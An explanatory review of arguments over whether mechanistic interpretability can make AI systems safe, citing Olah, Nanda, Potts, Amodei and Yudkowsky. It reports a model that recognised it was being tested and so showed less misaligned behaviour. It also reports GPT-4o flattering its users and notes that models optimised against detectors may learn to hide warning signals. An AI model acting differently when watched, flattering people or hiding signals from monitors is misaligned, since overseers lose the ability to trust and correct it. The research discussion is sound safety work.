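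People may also be able to learn concepts that are new to them. Wiblin's summary of the interview describes how Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to chess grandmasters, including former world champions. No human player had discovered these ideas. The work wouldn't settle Yudkowsky's question on Manifold, which covers only language models.

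Olah also explained why he wants each feature to have a single meaning. A hundred features that are each either present or absent have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about a million trillion trillion, which is too many for anyone to check one by one. If each feature means the same thing regardless of which others are present, a researcher can study the hundred features separately instead.

This approach assumes that networks represent features as directions. Olah accepted that the assumption might be wrong and compared it to the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. People who believed in caloric still built working engines, so he thinks researchers can learn a lot from a theory they later abandon. The comparison is less comforting for safety, because an auditor who finds no deceptive features in a network has to trust the theory about where to look, whereas an engineer can see whether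 an engine runs.

For a while, Olah expected his research to end with an explanation of why networks were too hard to read. The success of sparse autoencoders made him more hopeful, although he said the project "might still very well fail". He compared autoencoders to telescopes that reveal more stars as they improve, and the rest of the network to dark matter that researchers may never observe. Even in the part they can see, researchers mostly study features and small circuits, while the questions people care about concern the behaviour of the whole system. Olah hopes to find larger structures, like the organs of a body.

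In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to people who think interpretability can't work. They argue that faithful explanations of a system become more complicated as the system does, until they are useless. Potts, a Stanford University professor who works outside the AI safety community, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a better reason to try than to expect complete success, since biologists still can't fully explain a single cell.

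Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the optimists' assumption more formally, proposing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as work that produces explanations that describe causes inside the model and that an experiment could prove wrong. This definition helps separate real explanations from appealing stories, but it can't guarantee that a network's explanations are short enough to use.

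Sharkey and colleagues include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their review is the nearest thing to the field's own list of what it can't yet do. They divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. All of these remain open problems:

- **Splitting.** Nobody knows which parts are the right ones. Sparse autoencoders leave large errors, cost a lot to train on big models, and do not by themselves show how features interact.
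- **Describing.** Looking at the inputs that activate a part most strongly can give a misleading idea of what it does.
- **Checking.** Researchers need better ways to tell a correct explanation from a plausible one, including test networks whose workings they already know.
- **Using the results.** Researchers still have to show that their explanations help people monitor a system, control it, or predict what it will do in new situations.

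The review also lists social problems, such as how governments could use the findings. In one respect the review is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky's phrase, because someone with a plausible but mistaken explanation of a matrix doesn't realize that they don't understand it, while someone who finds it inscrutable at least knows that they don't.

An interpretability researcher at OpenAI still thinks complete understanding is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher's personal essay from December 2025, compares such understanding to having a proper debugger. Without a debugger, programmers add messages to their code, each of which gives them only a small clue about what the code is doing. With one, they can see the program's internal state and often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong.

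As evidence of progress, the essay describes a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour. It involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. Weight-sparse models can do tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the sparse models were trained to be readable.

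The author also acknowledges that the field has far to go. In one demanding test, researchers would predict how active each of a network's features will be on new text, using only written explanations of the features, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". They would then replace the network's real activations with those predictions. If the explanations were complete, the network would work as well as before. According to the essay, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. The author hopes the field can produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 model with roughly 1/1,500 as many weights as GPT-3, and admits that full understanding "might not even be possible".

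A reader of the essay thought it was not. No person could hold in their head everything a large model has learned. Even someone who answered one question at a time, with no time limit, could be certain of an answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it, which would require understanding the whole network. Strong evidence is also difficult to get, because when researchers disable one part, later parts sometimes compensate and hide what the first part was doing. The reader added that settling for strong evidence means giving up the ambitious goal.

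### What partial understanding is good for

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He now sees interpretability as one useful tool among several. Wiblin describes the change as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda has given up on guarantees, but he says that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful".

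Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help. If a harmful plan depended on a single concept, the chance of detecting it on any one occasion would be 81%. If the model kept using the concept, repeated checks would raise the chance towards 90%, but no further, because the tools would never show the remaining tenth of concepts. Something else would have to cover those, which is why Nanda wants several safeguards.

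Researchers can also misunderstand the part they think they can read. Nanda's example is the experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He admires the work but doubts that it edited the original fact. He compares the model's memory to a database in which the researchers left the original record, Paris, and added new records that outweigh it. If someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome". The difference between suppressing and deleting information matters if a company wants to release a model's weights after removing information about biological weapons, because suppressed information is much easier to recover.

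On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Its opening example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it could recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) said in much ruder terms that the field's ambitious work had contributed nothing to this result.

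The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. In the first half of 2024, the researchers made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where simple probes did better. They concluded that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody expected, but less useful when people already know what they are looking for.

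The team also thinks AGI may arrive fairly soon, and that today's models are capable enough for researchers to study some of the behaviour that worries them. It therefore tests its work on proxy tasks, its term for measurable problems in current models that resemble those it expects in future ones. A badly chosen task could mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector might score well by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss models that plan a deception carefully.

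The team recommends that researchers following their curiosity stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, to check whether they have found anything useful. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that open-ended research may produce more breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They also say they can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would succeed with more time.

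Early successes had brought tens of millions of dollars into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. The team's change of course confirmed some readers' old doubts. A long-standing sceptic who commented on the team's post thanked Nanda for being open about the change, since "most people pivot quietly". But the commenter thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and told the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture".

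Potts had already written in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. If he had to judge a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large, varied teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually. He advises the field to diversify away from safety.

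The work on Sonnet 4.5 came soon after Potts's post and is a fair candidate for the success story he wanted. As he had predicted, a behavioural test stopped working and researchers had to look inside the model. They used a much simpler method than most of those the field had spent its time on.

Simple methods may not work for long, however. A reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that several pragmatic approaches amount to finding a signal of bad behaviour and then optimising against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, though this reader favours interpretability. The reader thought a deeper understanding would hold up better, because developers could find and correct the cause of a problem instead of training the model until the signal disappeared.

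### Whether reading can keep up

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he thinks interpretability is behind. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

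He would bet strongly that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced systems, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, yet by his dates the systems could exist for at least two years before the MRI is ready.

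Amodei's proposals include more research, rules that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on exports of AI chips to China. He believes the export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even a two-year delay from the end of 2027 would last only until the end of 2029, just short of his earliest date. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also gives the leading developer about two years before others catch up, but he doubts that anyone would use the time well.

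Amodei also announced a nearer goal for Anthropic, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In October 2026 the company had three to fifteen months left, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Its 2026 results show progress. Anthropic's researchers found unspoken suspicions of being tested in Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, and changed some of a model's answers by replacing one hidden concept with another.

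These results fall well short of reliably detecting most problems. Anthropic's Jacobian lens still has large blind spots, and in the AuditBench experiments, questioning a model worked better than reading its activations. Researchers would also have difficulty verifying that a method detects most problems. They can count how many planted problems it finds, but they can't calculate its overall detection rate without knowing how many problems it missed.

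Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, is more hopeful. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a future in which engineers trace a model's problems to their causes and fix them with "surgical edits", much as they debug software. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this forecast, and Nanda's account of the Eiffel Tower experiment shows how an edit can appear to work without changing what the researchers meant to change.

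Interpretability research can also advance AI capabilities. Potts counts it as a success that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and he wants more results like this. Yudkowsky worried about this side effect of Olah's work. Such improvements might also make a network easier to understand, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Concessions on both sides

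Yudkowsky and these researchers have mostly commented on one another's work without debating directly. He has praised Olah's research, and by 2025 he and Soares were claiming only that people are currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system is safe.

Amodei concedes that developers can't meaningfully predict or rule out harmful behaviour in systems they don't understand. He is less persuaded by the arguments that training will make AI deceptive or power-seeking, which he calls vague. He sympathises both with people who find them compelling and with people who find them laughable. He blames the disagreement partly on the models' opacity, because nobody can observe a model having deceitful thoughts, so neither group has the evidence to persuade the other.

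Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more directly about MIRI's approach. One complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving alignment. This reader thought MIRI and Paul Christiano had at least tried to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, and so knew what they were giving up. The reader said Yudkowsky no longer considers that kind of progress plausible, but disagreed with him and wanted younger researchers to know they could still attempt it.

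Someone else replied that many people don't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. They expect a series of modest improvements to reduce the risk substantially, because most progress happens that way.

Modest improvements are more useful if people can apply what they learn from one AI system to the next. Yudkowsky doubts they can do this once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. Nanda has some hope, and told 80,000 Hours that if developers can be fairly confident an early system isn't sabotaging them, they might be able to become even more confident about its successor. He added that the question was really complicated and he didn't know the answer, but he did not think the idea was "completely doomed".
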